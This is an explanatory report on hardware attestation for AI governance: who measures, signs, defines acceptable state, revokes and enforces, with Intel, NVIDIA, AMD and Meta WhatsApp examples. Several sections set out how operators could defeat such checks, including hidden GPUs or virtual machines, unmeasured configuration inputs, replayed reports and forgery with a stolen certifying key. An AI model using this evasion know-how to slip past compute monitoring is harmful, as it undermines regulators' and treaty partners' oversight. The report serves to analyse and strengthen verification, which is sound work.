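# Trust and authority in hardware-based AI verification: who measures, signs, sets the standard, revokes and enforces

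## What are the roles in a hardware verification scheme?

Hardware-based AI verification uses the chips that train and run AI models to produce signed evidence about what those chips are, where they are and what software they run. A regulator, customer or treaty partner can check that evidence remotely instead of taking the owner's word.

Several rules already depend on such facts. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed these rules and found that the compute thresholds rely on figures reported by the developers themselves. The export controls provide no way to confirm who uses a chip after its sale, or whether a buyer has moved it on through a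 third country.

Signed evidence from the chip could close part of that gap. How much it closes depends on the people and firms who take the measurements, hold the signing keys, decide which software is acceptable, can withdraw approval, and act when a check fails.

### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a different string, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files share a hash. A hash can therefore identify a piece of software. When a server with these features starts, each layer of code hashes the next layer before handing over control, so normally no layer hashes itself. The hardware records these hashes, which are called measurements. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the main reference document on remote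 attestation. It gives the example of start-up code in read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system.

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The sender signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To learn whose key it is, the checker uses a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Checking the certificate takes another key, which may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the checker has decided in advance to accept. For an AI chip, this chain normally ends at a root key belonging to the chip maker.

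The root of trust is at the other end of the chain, inside the chip. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers usually build it by burning secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives its private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the corresponding public key. No lower layer can check the root of trust. If the secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, every report that depends on them loses its value.

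A nonce is an unpredictable, single-use number that the checker sends so that nobody can answer with an old report. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's administrator and can attest to what the machine loaded there. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature, and NVIDIA's AI chips have had a comparable mode since the H100.

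### One check from start to finish

In attestation, a device produces a signed report about its identity and state so that a distant party can check it. Intel (2026) documents a commercial attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, for machines that combine an Intel processor with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs). Suppose a company will release a secret AI model to a rented machine only if the machine is in an approved state. The check runs as follows.

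1. The verification service sends a nonce to the machine.
2. Software on the machine collects one report from the processor's TEE and another from the GPU. Each report contains the measurements and a nonce, and each carries the signature of the chip that made it.
3. Intel's service checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to a second service, which NVIDIA runs.
4. NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's certificate chain, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in it. It checks the signature, compares the returned nonce with the one sent, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA has published for that version of the driver and firmware.
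5. NVIDIA's service returns a signed result. Intel's service adds it to its own findings and issues one signed token.
6. The company reads the token and releases the key that decrypts the model, or refuses.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces the checker's work to three tests: the signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement must match a list the checker trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. One test can pass while another fails. Intel's sample result for two of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs has separate fields for the nonce, the signature, the certificate's status and the comparison of measurements, and another for the overall pass or fail.

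A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the checker sent the nonce, but not when the chip took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that values recorded at start-up may be old by the time of signing, and the software can change in between. It can also change after the report is sent. Trask and colleagues describe a protected machine left open to remote login, where an administrator could alter the code after the signed hash has gone out. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw in the freshness check itself, in sample schemes from Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. The schemes are for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores and signs measurements.

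### Seven roles and five powers

RFC 9334 defines seven roles. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document, so nobody has to comply with it, but its vocabulary has spread.

In the example above, the rented machine is the Attester, which produces evidence about itself. Intel and NVIDIA are Endorsers, because they issue certificates confirming that the signing keys belong to genuine devices. They are also Reference Value Providers, because they supply the measurements that approved components should produce. The two online services are Verifiers, which compare the evidence with the certificates and reference values and issue a result. The company's key server is the Relying Party, which acts on that result. The Verifier Owner sets the policy by which the Verifier judges evidence, and the Relying Party Owner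 sets the policy for how the Relying Party acts on the result.

One organisation can hold several roles. For NVIDIA's networking products, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company is both Endorser and Reference Value Provider. NVIDIA holds even more of the roles for its GPUs. It designs the chips and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, runs the service that hosts the reference values, the service that verifies reports against them, and the service that answers queries about whether a certificate is still valid. RFC 9334 permits such combinations but makes implementers responsible for confirming that their security assumptions still hold when the roles are not separated.

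The five powers matter more than the seven roles for questions of authority. The table shows who holds each power over the GPU in the Intel and NVIDIA example.

| Power | What the holder does | Role in RFC 9334 | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Hashes firmware, software and configuration as they load | Attester | The GPU and its firmware, which NVIDIA designed |
| Signing | Signs the report, and certifies the key that signs it | Attester signs; Endorser certifies | The GPU signs; NVIDIA certifies |
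| Defining acceptable state | Publishes reference values and writes the policy for judging evidence | Reference Value Provider; Verifier Owner | NVIDIA for driver and firmware; the company may add its own policy |
| Revoking | Withdraws trust from a key, a device or a software version | No role of its own | NVIDIA, through its certificate status service |
| Enforcing | Releases a key, grants a licence or refuses | Relying Party, under its Owner's policy | The company that holds the model's key |

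RFC 9334 defines no separate role for revocation. It requires Verifiers and Relying Parties to check whether the issuer has revoked any certificate they use, but it doesn't specify who may order a revocation or on what grounds. Firms can settle that between themselves by contract, but in a scheme that decides whether a country's data centre may keep running, the power to revoke is among the most contested.

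The Verifier has no row because an honest Verifier applies standards that others have set. A dishonest Verifier could pass anything, because a Relying Party often receives only the signed result, without the underlying evidence. An unavailable Verifier can also block a machine. If NVIDIA's service does not respond, Intel's service issues no token, and under RFC 9334 a Relying Party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a good result. Intel offers a locally installed substitute for NVIDIA's verifier, but it still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

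An Endorser's certificate establishes only that a device is what the maker says it is. Birkholz and colleagues compare this with a company network, where an employer wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given brand. A regulator would face the same problem with AI chips. NVIDIA's certificate can show that a chip is a genuine H100, but a separate record has to show that this particular H100 is licensed to be where it is.

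### A valid signature on a forbidden program

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) describes a small experiment showing that a verifier can confirm where a report came from and still reject it. He used a software emulator of a TPM and recorded a value representing the machine's AI model in one of its registers. The report passed when it had the expected value and a fresh nonce. When he changed the value, as if the operator had swapped the model, the signature was still valid because the same module had signed the report in the normal way, but the value no longer matched the reference. When he replayed the earlier good report against a new nonce, it failed the freshness check. The emulator has no physical protection, so the experiment demonstrates the logic of the checks but not how well real hardware resists tampering.

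Suppose a regulator permits only one audited version of a model, and the operator loads another. A genuine chip measures the loaded version, signs the measurement and sends it. The certificate is valid, the nonce is fresh and the report is accurate, but the operator is in breach. Only comparing the measurement with a list of permitted versions reveals the breach, so whoever writes the list decides what counts as one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines each field of the verification result, also separates the two checks, with one field for whether the report's signature is verified and another for whether the measurements match.

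NVIDIA's published values for a GPU cover its driver and firmware, so even a perfect result for the GPU doesn't establish which AI model is running on it. Sokolov notes that to attest to a model, somebody has to build the system so that it measures the model as well, and not every deployment does so.

Even a full match shows only that the approved software loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, stresses that someone still has to read the source code, judge whether it obeys the policy, and confirm that the running program came from that code. A larger problem, she writes, is that an auditor can verify one protected virtual machine (a simulated computer, of which one server can run many) while the server's owner runs a second one beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. Every report the auditor receives could still be authentic.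 By her rough estimate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, who hid 1 per cent of them would reach $10^{24}$ operations on the hidden GPUs in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

### Operators and custodians

RFC 9334 was written for devices in general and does not have separate names for two parties that are important to distinguish in a data centre. The operator decides what AI workload runs, while the custodian has physical possession of the machines. One party may do both.

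Possession matters because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in ways that software access doesn't allow. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one in someone else's hands, and that some owners will want to act as Endorser only for their own devices. The makers of TEEs designed them to guard against the company hosting the machine, which might spy on its customer. A regulator often worries instead that the customer is breaking the rule. The same chip may have to guard against the host in one case and the customer in another.

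Most arrangements fall into one of three cases. A cloud customer is an operator without custody, because it controls the software inside its rented machines but cannot open the server. The cloud company can open it, and has its own interests. An AI lab with its own machines is both operator and custodian, so the party under inspection also controls physical access to the hardware. A state-backed owner may also hold both roles, and Gloria Z adds that a state can bring further resources, such as intelligence services and leverage over the firms that make the hardware.

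The threat model describes who might cheat, with what access and by which attacks, and it changes from case to case. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. This ranks them by resources, which do not determine who has custody of the hardware. A small firm has custody of the machines in its own server room, while a government renting cloud machines through a front company has no custody of them. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that protection against tampering may have to withstand state-level attackers. Ansari considers absolute resistance the wrong standard and asks for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, by analogy with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers can meet this standard more easily, but it helps only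 if somebody can inspect the hardware for evidence and the custodian cannot keep that person out.

### Where the trust goes

Attestation reduces how much a checker must trust the operator but increases how much it must trust others. Sokolov argues that trust is still needed, since the checker now depends on the hardware vendor's endorsements and on the Verifier's independence. Trask and colleagues likewise decline to call their system "trustless". In their account, defeating a TEE's guarantees would require collusion between the machines' operator and the chipmaker.

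One pilot shows how much depends on which companies fill these roles. Outside evaluators tested a Google model with secret questions inside a protected NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud, so that Google would not learn the questions. Google was both the model's supplier and the custodian. The evaluators could inspect the open-source software, rebuild it and compare the resulting hashes with those in the signed report, so they did not have to rely on Google's description of it. The processor's microcode and lowest firmware are closed, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers for those layers and for the keys that signed the report.

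That may be a good trade-off for a commercial test. A treaty partner would scrutinize it more closely, because the chip maker could do more than supply a faulty design. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new key, could in principle produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip.

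## Who measures the machine, and who signs the result?

Before anyone can check a report, a chip maker has to give the chip a secret key and certify it, and several layers of code have to measure one another as the machine starts. A fault or a dishonest party at any of these steps can make the final report false.

### From the factory to the report

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes one such chain in detail. Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, on its own servers, and it wants to show users that it can't read their messages there. The servers pair AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. On the AMD side, the chain works as follows.

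1. AMD fuses a unique secret into the Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the main chip.
2. The Secure Processor combines the secret with the version numbers of its firmware to derive a signing key. A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new key.
3. AMD certifies the public half of that key. An intermediate AMD key signs the chip's certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate's. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root built in, so the phone can check the whole chain.
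4. When a protected virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor hashes its initial contents: the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up options and a small start-up file system.
5. The start-up file system holds the expected hash of the main file system and checks it before handing over. A program in the main file system then checks the application.
6. When a phone connects, the virtual machine creates a new key pair for the connection and requests a report. The Secure Processor signs the hash from step 4, the firmware versions, and a short field of data that the virtual machine supplies. This field ties the report to the new key and to the phone's nonce.

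Step 2 is meant to stop old, vulnerable firmware from passing as new. Trask and colleagues argue that because the firmware version is bound into the signing key, a machine cannot misreport which version it is running, and a checker can refuse anything below a chosen version. This argument depends on the Secure Processor's start-up code being secure. On one older AMD generation, researchers with physical access extracted keys for arbitrary firmware versions.

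Other hardware keeps a running record of the start-up. A TPM has registers that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. If $R_{n-1}$ is the register's current value and $m_n$ is the hash of the next stage, the new value is

$$R_n = H(R_{n-1} \,\|\, m_n),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two strings. Altering one stage, or changing the order, gives a different final value. A stage that has already run can't erase its own entry without restarting the machine.

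The GPU has its own start-up sequence. In NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, a dedicated security processor starts first, from read-only memory inside the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps. The driver on the server sends the security processor the location, hash and signature of the next piece of firmware. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the software that manages the GPU.

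The signature check prevents the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, while the measurement lets an outsider learn which signed version is running. NVIDIA therefore controls which firmware the GPU can run. AMD doesn't have that control over the software in a virtual machine, because its hardware will hash and report whatever the customer loads.

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, records the measurements in its certificates. According to NVIDIA, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its reports with the key for that last certificate.

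### Combining the processor's report with the GPU's

A processor's report covers the virtual machine but not the GPUs attached to it, which have their own memory and firmware. A large model may need several GPUs, so a checker needs evidence about each one.

Which NVIDIA GPUs a customer can attest depends on the service as well as the chip. NVIDIA's recent data-centre generations are Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. In June 2026, Intel listed the Hopper H100 and the Blackwell B200 for its combined attestation, with either one GPU or several. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers all three generations but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. In that service, software on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU, and NVIDIA's verifier compares them with its reference values daily or on demand.

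In Intel's arrangement, described earlier, a remote service receives reports from the processor and the GPU and has both checked. In Meta's, the virtual machine itself checks the GPU's report. While starting up, it requests a signed report from the GPU, validates it, and compares it with reference values that Meta fetched from NVIDIA beforehand. The virtual machine also accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, and it shuts down if any check fails.

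The checks that Meta lists for the phone cover only AMD's report, so the phone has to infer that the GPU is good. AMD's signature covers the hash of the virtual machine, and the software with that hash will not run if its check finds a bad GPU, so a virtual machine that answers must have a good one. The inference fails if the software skips the check, even if AMD's report is valid. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that the machines running the language models did not verify NVIDIA's GPU attestation at that stage, and they recommended a further review once Meta had finished that part.

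Tinfoil, whose private AI service also runs in protected virtual machines, uses a third arrangement. According to Gloria Z, a small program runs first, enforces the settings in a measured configuration file, and fetches reports from the attached GPUs. It then adds the results of the GPU check to the processor's report, so the remote party receives a record of that check.

Even when a machine contains chips from two makers, a forger may need to fake only one maker's report. Deceiving Intel's service would take false reports from both the processor and the GPU. In Meta's arrangement, a false AMD report would be enough, because the phone infers the GPU's state from it.

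The chip generation also affects what a successful check means. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of Blackwell GPUs attached to an Intel processor. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, and the system encrypts the link between processor and GPU as well as the NVLink connections between GPUs. Meta notes that Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic. Eight Hopper GPUs could therefore pass every check and still exchange data that someone with the right equipment could read.

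### What the hash leaves out

A measurement covers only what the designers chose to hash. In February 2025, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent twelve engineer-weeks auditing Meta's system, assuming that Meta's own staff might attack it. They found 28 issues and rated eight high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most instructive ones.

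One problem was that the virtual machine read a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement. The file could set environment variables, which are values that a program receives when it starts. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. An insider at Meta could have used it to insert code that copied every message to another server. The hash would still have matched, because nothing it covered had changed. Meta now blocks dangerous variables and restricts the characters that the others may contain.

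Another problem concerned the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The server's owner controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and supplies these tables to them. The auditors found that a malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory. The virtual machine would grant the access, and the report would again look correct. Meta wrote a custom bootloader so that tampering with the tables changes the measurement.

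Both repairs follow the rule that either the hash covers an input or the software treats that input as hostile. To apply the rule to an AI data centre, an inspector would need a list of every input the software accepts, which takes access to the source code and a lot of skilled labour. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such schemes to fail, because a cheat can exploit it without breaking any cryptography.

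Two further findings concerned checks the phone failed to make. The app accepted the firmware version in the report when it should have read the version from AMD's certificate. Compromised old firmware could therefore have reported a newer version, which defeats the purpose of binding the version into the key. The report also contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a virtual machine once and copied its report and connection keys could have kept impersonating it from anywhere. Meta fixed both problems before launch.

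Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly addressed four. The eight it left unresolved were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment rather than to fundamental flaws in TEEs. That is a fair reading of the examples above, since each had a fix. But Meta had designed this system to withstand its own insiders, and it still had eight serious faults when outsiders first examined it. Trail of Bits expects other deployments to repeat such mistakes. An operator that wants to cheat would also have no reason to hire auditors or fix what they find.

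AMD's Secure Processor computes the launch hash itself, but it also signs a field of data that the virtual machine fills in, without checking whether the contents are true. In Meta's system, evidence about the application reaches the phone through that field. Hess and colleagues reviewed an early version of this plan, which loaded applications in separate containers, and warned that an application that broke out of its container could produce reports with genuine signatures but false measurements of itself. They advised Meta to check each application against a public log before loading it, so that an attacker would at least have to publish the malicious version. The current white paper describes such a check.

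Changes after launch are a similar problem. Gloria Z points out that a compromised operating system could alter programs, libraries or settings while running, and that a monitoring program may be among the measured files but never run. Meta reboots its virtual machines regularly, which limits how old the launch hash in a report can be.

Measurements can also change for innocent reasons. Hopper GPUs have a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA warns that the repair alters the GPU's measurements, and that drivers before version 550.127.05 don't accept the new values, so attestation fails. An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would wrongly accuse the owner of a repaired chip.

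### The machines that never report

All of these gaps concern a machine that produces a report. An operator can also run a second virtual machine and never mention it, or leave some chips off the declared list.

The arithmetic behind Gloria Z's estimate for hidden GPUs is short. Her 10,000 accelerators, at $10^{15}$ operations a second each, perform $10^{19}$ a second in total, so the hidden 1 per cent performs $10^{17}$. Reaching the treaty proposal's threshold of $10^{24}$ operations then takes

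$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

Hiding 10 per cent would cut the 116 days to less than 12, and hiding 0.1 per cent would stretch them to just over three years. The calculation assumes that the hidden chips run at full speed without interruption. At an average of 40 per cent of that speed, the 116 days would become about 290.

An inspector would want to know how many chips can go missing before the limit is at risk. At full speed, about 32 of these accelerators, or four servers of eight, reach $10^{24}$ operations in a year. At 40 per cent of full speed, it takes about 80. These numbers do not depend on the size of the data centre, so an inspector has to account for a larger share of the chips at a larger site to give the same assurance. Thirty-two chips are 0.3 per cent of a site with 10,000 accelerators and 0.03 per cent of a site with 100,000.

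A hidden virtual machine on a declared server is the easier case, because it needs a GPU to do much AI work. If the inspector has a list of every GPU on the site and requires each one to appear in the report of an approved virtual machine, any GPU used by the hidden one will be missing from those reports. A separate report from the GPU wouldn't be enough, because the hidden virtual machine could be running NVIDIA's approved driver and firmware.

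An inspector can't notice a missing report from a chip that isn't on the list, so finding such a chip requires other evidence. Gloria Z suggests metering the site's power and network traffic, and rerunning randomly chosen declared workloads. She also suggests requiring a GPU to compute quickly with data it should be holding in memory, which would reveal whether a different model had been swapped in. It is unclear whether such methods could find a discrepancy as small as 1 per cent. Ansari found no published study that gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption.

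A counter on the chip could record the total number of operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already has performance counters for this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. He thinks proper metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it and that deploying it widely would take another four years.

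Metering also conflicts with confidentiality. When an NVIDIA GPU enters its protected mode, it locks several interfaces that might leak data to the server's owner, and Meta's white paper lists the performance counters among them. Counters can reveal details of what a program is doing, and researchers have used a processor's counters to recover secrets from a TEE. A meter for regulators would have to report a total without exposing those details. It would also be useless on a chip whose owner never connects it to a verifier.

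### Why custody of the keys matters most

Anyone who controls a key that a chip maker uses to certify its products can forge a report without having a chip. They generate a new key pair on an ordinary laptop and sign a certificate stating that it belongs to a genuine chip. They then write a report containing the approved measurements, wait for the verifier's nonce, insert it and sign the report with the new key. The verifier finds a valid certificate chain, matching measurements and a fresh nonce. Careful measurement does not prevent this, because the forger copies the approved measurements into the report.

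Several people or offices may hold such a key. NVIDIA describes the key hierarchy for the TPMs in its switch trays, the networking units of a rack. An internal service manages the root key, which certifies an intermediate key kept at NVIDIA's headquarters. The intermediate key certifies keys for the manufacturing facilities, and those keys certify the individual devices. A forger with one factory's key could therefore certify a fake switch tray without the key held at headquarters.

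The owner of the equipment can't substitute a certifier it trusts more. For the external roots of trust in its networking products, NVIDIA (2026) states that it supports only certificates that lead back to its own root. A regulator or a foreign customer may add its own checks but can't remove NVIDIA from the chain.

The loss of a single chip's key should do much less damage, since a thief can imitate only that chip, but this protection depends on the verifier checking which chip it is talking to. Hess and colleagues found that phones running WhatsApp accepted a report from any suitable AMD processor, whether or not it belonged to Meta. Someone who bought one processor, extracted its key and got between the phones and Meta's servers could have posed as the whole service.

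The auditors proposed that Meta issue a second certificate containing the processor's serial number. The phone would check that this number matches the one in AMD's certificate, and Meta would list every authorised processor in a public log. Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines.

AMD also lets a cloud company load one signing key into many processors. Hess and colleagues advised Meta against this. An insider could extract the shared key from one compromised processor that never appeared in any log, and outside auditors could not detect it.

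| Key lost | What a forger can do | What a verifier can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Sign false reports as that chip | Reject that chip, provided it checks which chip is reporting |
| A key shared by many processors | Sign false reports that could come from any of them | Reject the key, which affects all of them |
| A factory's certifying key | Invent any number of devices | Reject everything the factory certified, including genuine devices |
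| The maker's root key | Invent devices and new certifying keys | Replace the root in every verifier, after the maker has certified its genuine devices again |

Theft of one chip's key is also easier to notice than theft of the maker's certifying key. If the real chip is still working, the same identity may turn up in two places, whereas a device invented with the maker's key has no real counterpart to duplicate. The usual precaution of short-lived certificates doesn't help much against theft of the maker's key either. Hess and colleagues suggested that certificates should last about an hour for a connection and about a day for a server, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but somebody with the maker's key can issue a fresh certificate whenever the old one expires.

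Better verification software doesn't solve the problem. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that runs the code for each type of chip in an isolated compartment, so that a bug in one maker's code can't compromise the checks on another's. This is an improvement for anyone who has to accept many kinds of hardware, but the design still assumes that the chips sign only true measurements and that the system for certifying their keys is secure.

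### Open designs, unclonable chips and factory audits

One proposed remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust, as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Ansari reports a proposal to use one of the two projects' designs in a "guarantee processor", a separate chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor everything passing in and out of an AI chip.

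An open root of trust would help a good deal in catching honest mistakes, because rival governments could each examine the same design for flaws. Today even specialists have trouble checking NVIDIA's protected mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct much of how it works by modifying drivers and intercepting their messages. Where the software was closed, the paper offers what it calls reasoned speculation. It concludes that the lack of public specifications hinders thorough verification.

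However, they would be examining a design rather than the manufactured chip in the server. A dishonest manufacturer could add a circuit that leaks the key, or build a different chip, and the published design would look the same. Gloria Z accepts that fabrication and supply chains remain opaque, but still thinks open designs do a lot to make chips verifiable. An open root of trust also leaves the rest of the GPU closed and does not determine who holds the certifying keys.

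With a physically unclonable function, the factory doesn't have to choose a secret and burn it into the chip, so it has no list of secrets to lose. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between chips of the same design, and a circuit can turn these into a number that is unique to one chip. The chip can regenerate its key from this number whenever it needs it. Gloria Z mentions these functions as a possible way to avoid trusting the maker with the keys.

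Unclonable circuits solve only part of the problem. Somebody still has to record which public key belongs to which genuine chip, and a verifier has to trust that record. A maker could generate a key on a laptop and certify that it came from an unclonable circuit in a device that doesn't exist. The technique protects against theft of the factory's secrets, but not against a maker that lies, perhaps because a government has ordered it to.

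*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses no vendor key. It identifies a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, which a customer can measure without special access, and adds evidence of where the machine is on the network. The paper presents this method as suited to consumer cards that lack a TEE. An inspector could use it as a second check on whether a particular chip exists, but it doesn't establish what firmware or software the chip is running.

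The remaining remedy is to audit the people who issue the keys. NVIDIA publishes certificate policies for its device identities, and an auditor could check practice against them. The auditor could watch the factory create and certify keys, check who has access to the certifying key, and compare the number of certificates with the number of chips made. Hess and colleagues recommended similar checks at the other end of the supply chain. Security staff and outside reviewers would inspect new hardware when it arrives at Meta, and staff would watch its installation and fix numbered seals to the enclosure.

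An audit covers only the period when the auditor is present. If somebody copied the certifying key a year earlier, the copy would still work, even if the factory's current conduct were faultless. Gloria Z says that access to the manufacturing process transfers the need for trust to the auditor. Two governments that distrust each other would then have to agree on an auditor.

A public log of certificates would make the audit continuous. If verifiers refused any chip whose certificate was missing from the log, a forger would have to list each invented chip publicly, and others could compare the number of entries with the number of chips the maker produced. This check depends on the company that runs the log and on a reliable count of the chips that exist. Meta's log is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains, and Hess and colleagues listed its reliance on one honest central party among their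 findings.

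## Who decides which state is acceptable, and who withdraws approval?

After a verifier trusts the key that signed a report, it must still check whether the measurements in the report are acceptable. The supplier publishes the expected measurements for each genuine version of its firmware, and the Verifier Owner decides which of those versions and which workloads to allow.

Suppose NVIDIA has released ten versions of a GPU's firmware and researchers find a serious flaw in the first six. All ten still have correct reference values, because a reference value records only a version's hash. A GPU running version 4 matches its reference value, so somebody has to decide separately that version 4 is no longer safe enough. People often confuse whether firmware matches its reference value with whether it is acceptable, because a customer may see only a single pass or fail result. Meta separates the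 two questions by adding its own list of permitted versions to NVIDIA's reference values.

In principle, a Verifier Owner could avoid the supplier's list by recording the measurements of a machine it believes to be sound. Sokolov obtained the reference for his small experiment this way. But if someone had already tampered with that machine, the tampered state would become the standard.

### NVIDIA's manifests

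NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. NVIDIA generates the firmware manifests as part of building the VBIOS. A public service distributes the manifests, according to a page on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki. A verifier can request a list of all manifests or download one by its identifier, such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", which combines the component type, chip design and version.

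The fields in NVIDIA's verification results show how a verifier uses these files.

1. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's information and fetches the two matching manifests.
2. It checks each manifest's format, signature and certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. Without this step, anyone who could substitute a false manifest could make altered software pass.
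3. It confirms that each manifest is for the version the GPU is running.
4. It compares the measurements one by one. Each has a numbered position, and the two manifests must not both supply an active value for the same position.

If NVIDIA has published no manifest for a version, the lookup fails. In that case, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to check the list of supported versions and, if the problem persists, to stop using the failing version. An owner can be stricter than NVIDIA by refusing some versions that have manifests, but it would have to create its own reference values to be more lenient.

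NVIDIA also lets customers write a policy. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes an older version that used a file of required conditions, such as the presence of a GPU and a valid certificate chain. The software ignored a second file, meant for the policy on judging evidence. The contents of *Attestation SDK C++*, NVIDIA's guide to its current toolkit, list settings for both an evidence policy and a relying party's policy. A regulator would need to check more than whether a GPU is genuine. The attestation results include the driver version, the VBIOS version and whether debugging is enabled, so a policy could require a minimum version and reject any GPU in debug mode.

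### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's own Remote Attestation Service for its security and simplicity. The customer's machine collects the evidence and NVIDIA does the rest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software lists two error codes from the service that refer to an enclave and to a "Nitro Attestation Document". They suggest that NVIDIA runs at least part of the checking inside Nitro, Amazon's protected environment. If so, a cloud company also has a part in NVIDIA's verifier.

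The customer can instead run the comparison itself with the software described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, but that software still depends on NVIDIA's online services. An organisation can also install Trustee, an open-source verifier from another source, on machines it trusts, but NVIDIA's setup instructions configure Trustee to send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for judgement by default.

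A cloud provider may also run a verifier for its customers, which can be convenient because, as Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explain, clouds wrap the chip's evidence in their own formats. Trustee has to treat Intel and AMD protected virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure as separate platforms from those running on the same chips elsewhere. But the cloud provider is also the custodian. If a customer wants proof that the provider can't read its data, the provider's verdict adds little to its promise. The verdict is worth more to a regulator who suspects the customer, provided the cloud has no reason to protect that customer.

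Using two companies' verifiers doesn't necessarily provide a second opinion on any one chip. Intel describes its service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers for one machine, but each company judges only its own chip.

At present, the operator of a verifier has to install code for every kind of chip it wants to support. Trustee, for example, includes 11 such modules. In TrustMee, a verifier design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, the machine under inspection instead names the program that can check its evidence, or sends the program with the evidence. The verifier runs this program in isolation, applies its own policy to the output and signs the result. The paper calls such evidence "self-verifying".

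To stop a cheat from supplying a program that always passes, the verifier hashes the program and includes the hash in its signed result, along with the signer's public key if the program is signed. The policy then accepts only authorised programs. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output, since a malicious program could output a false report of having checked an Intel chip so that Intel's reference values are applied.

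The Verifier Owner can authorise one exact hash or anything a named company has signed. An exact hash prevents a return to an older, faulty program, but the owner must update its list after every release. Trusting the signer avoids that work but lets the signer decide which versions are acceptable, so the verifier must enforce expiry dates and revocation. Either way, an error in an authorised program can produce a wrong result that TrustMee cannot detect.

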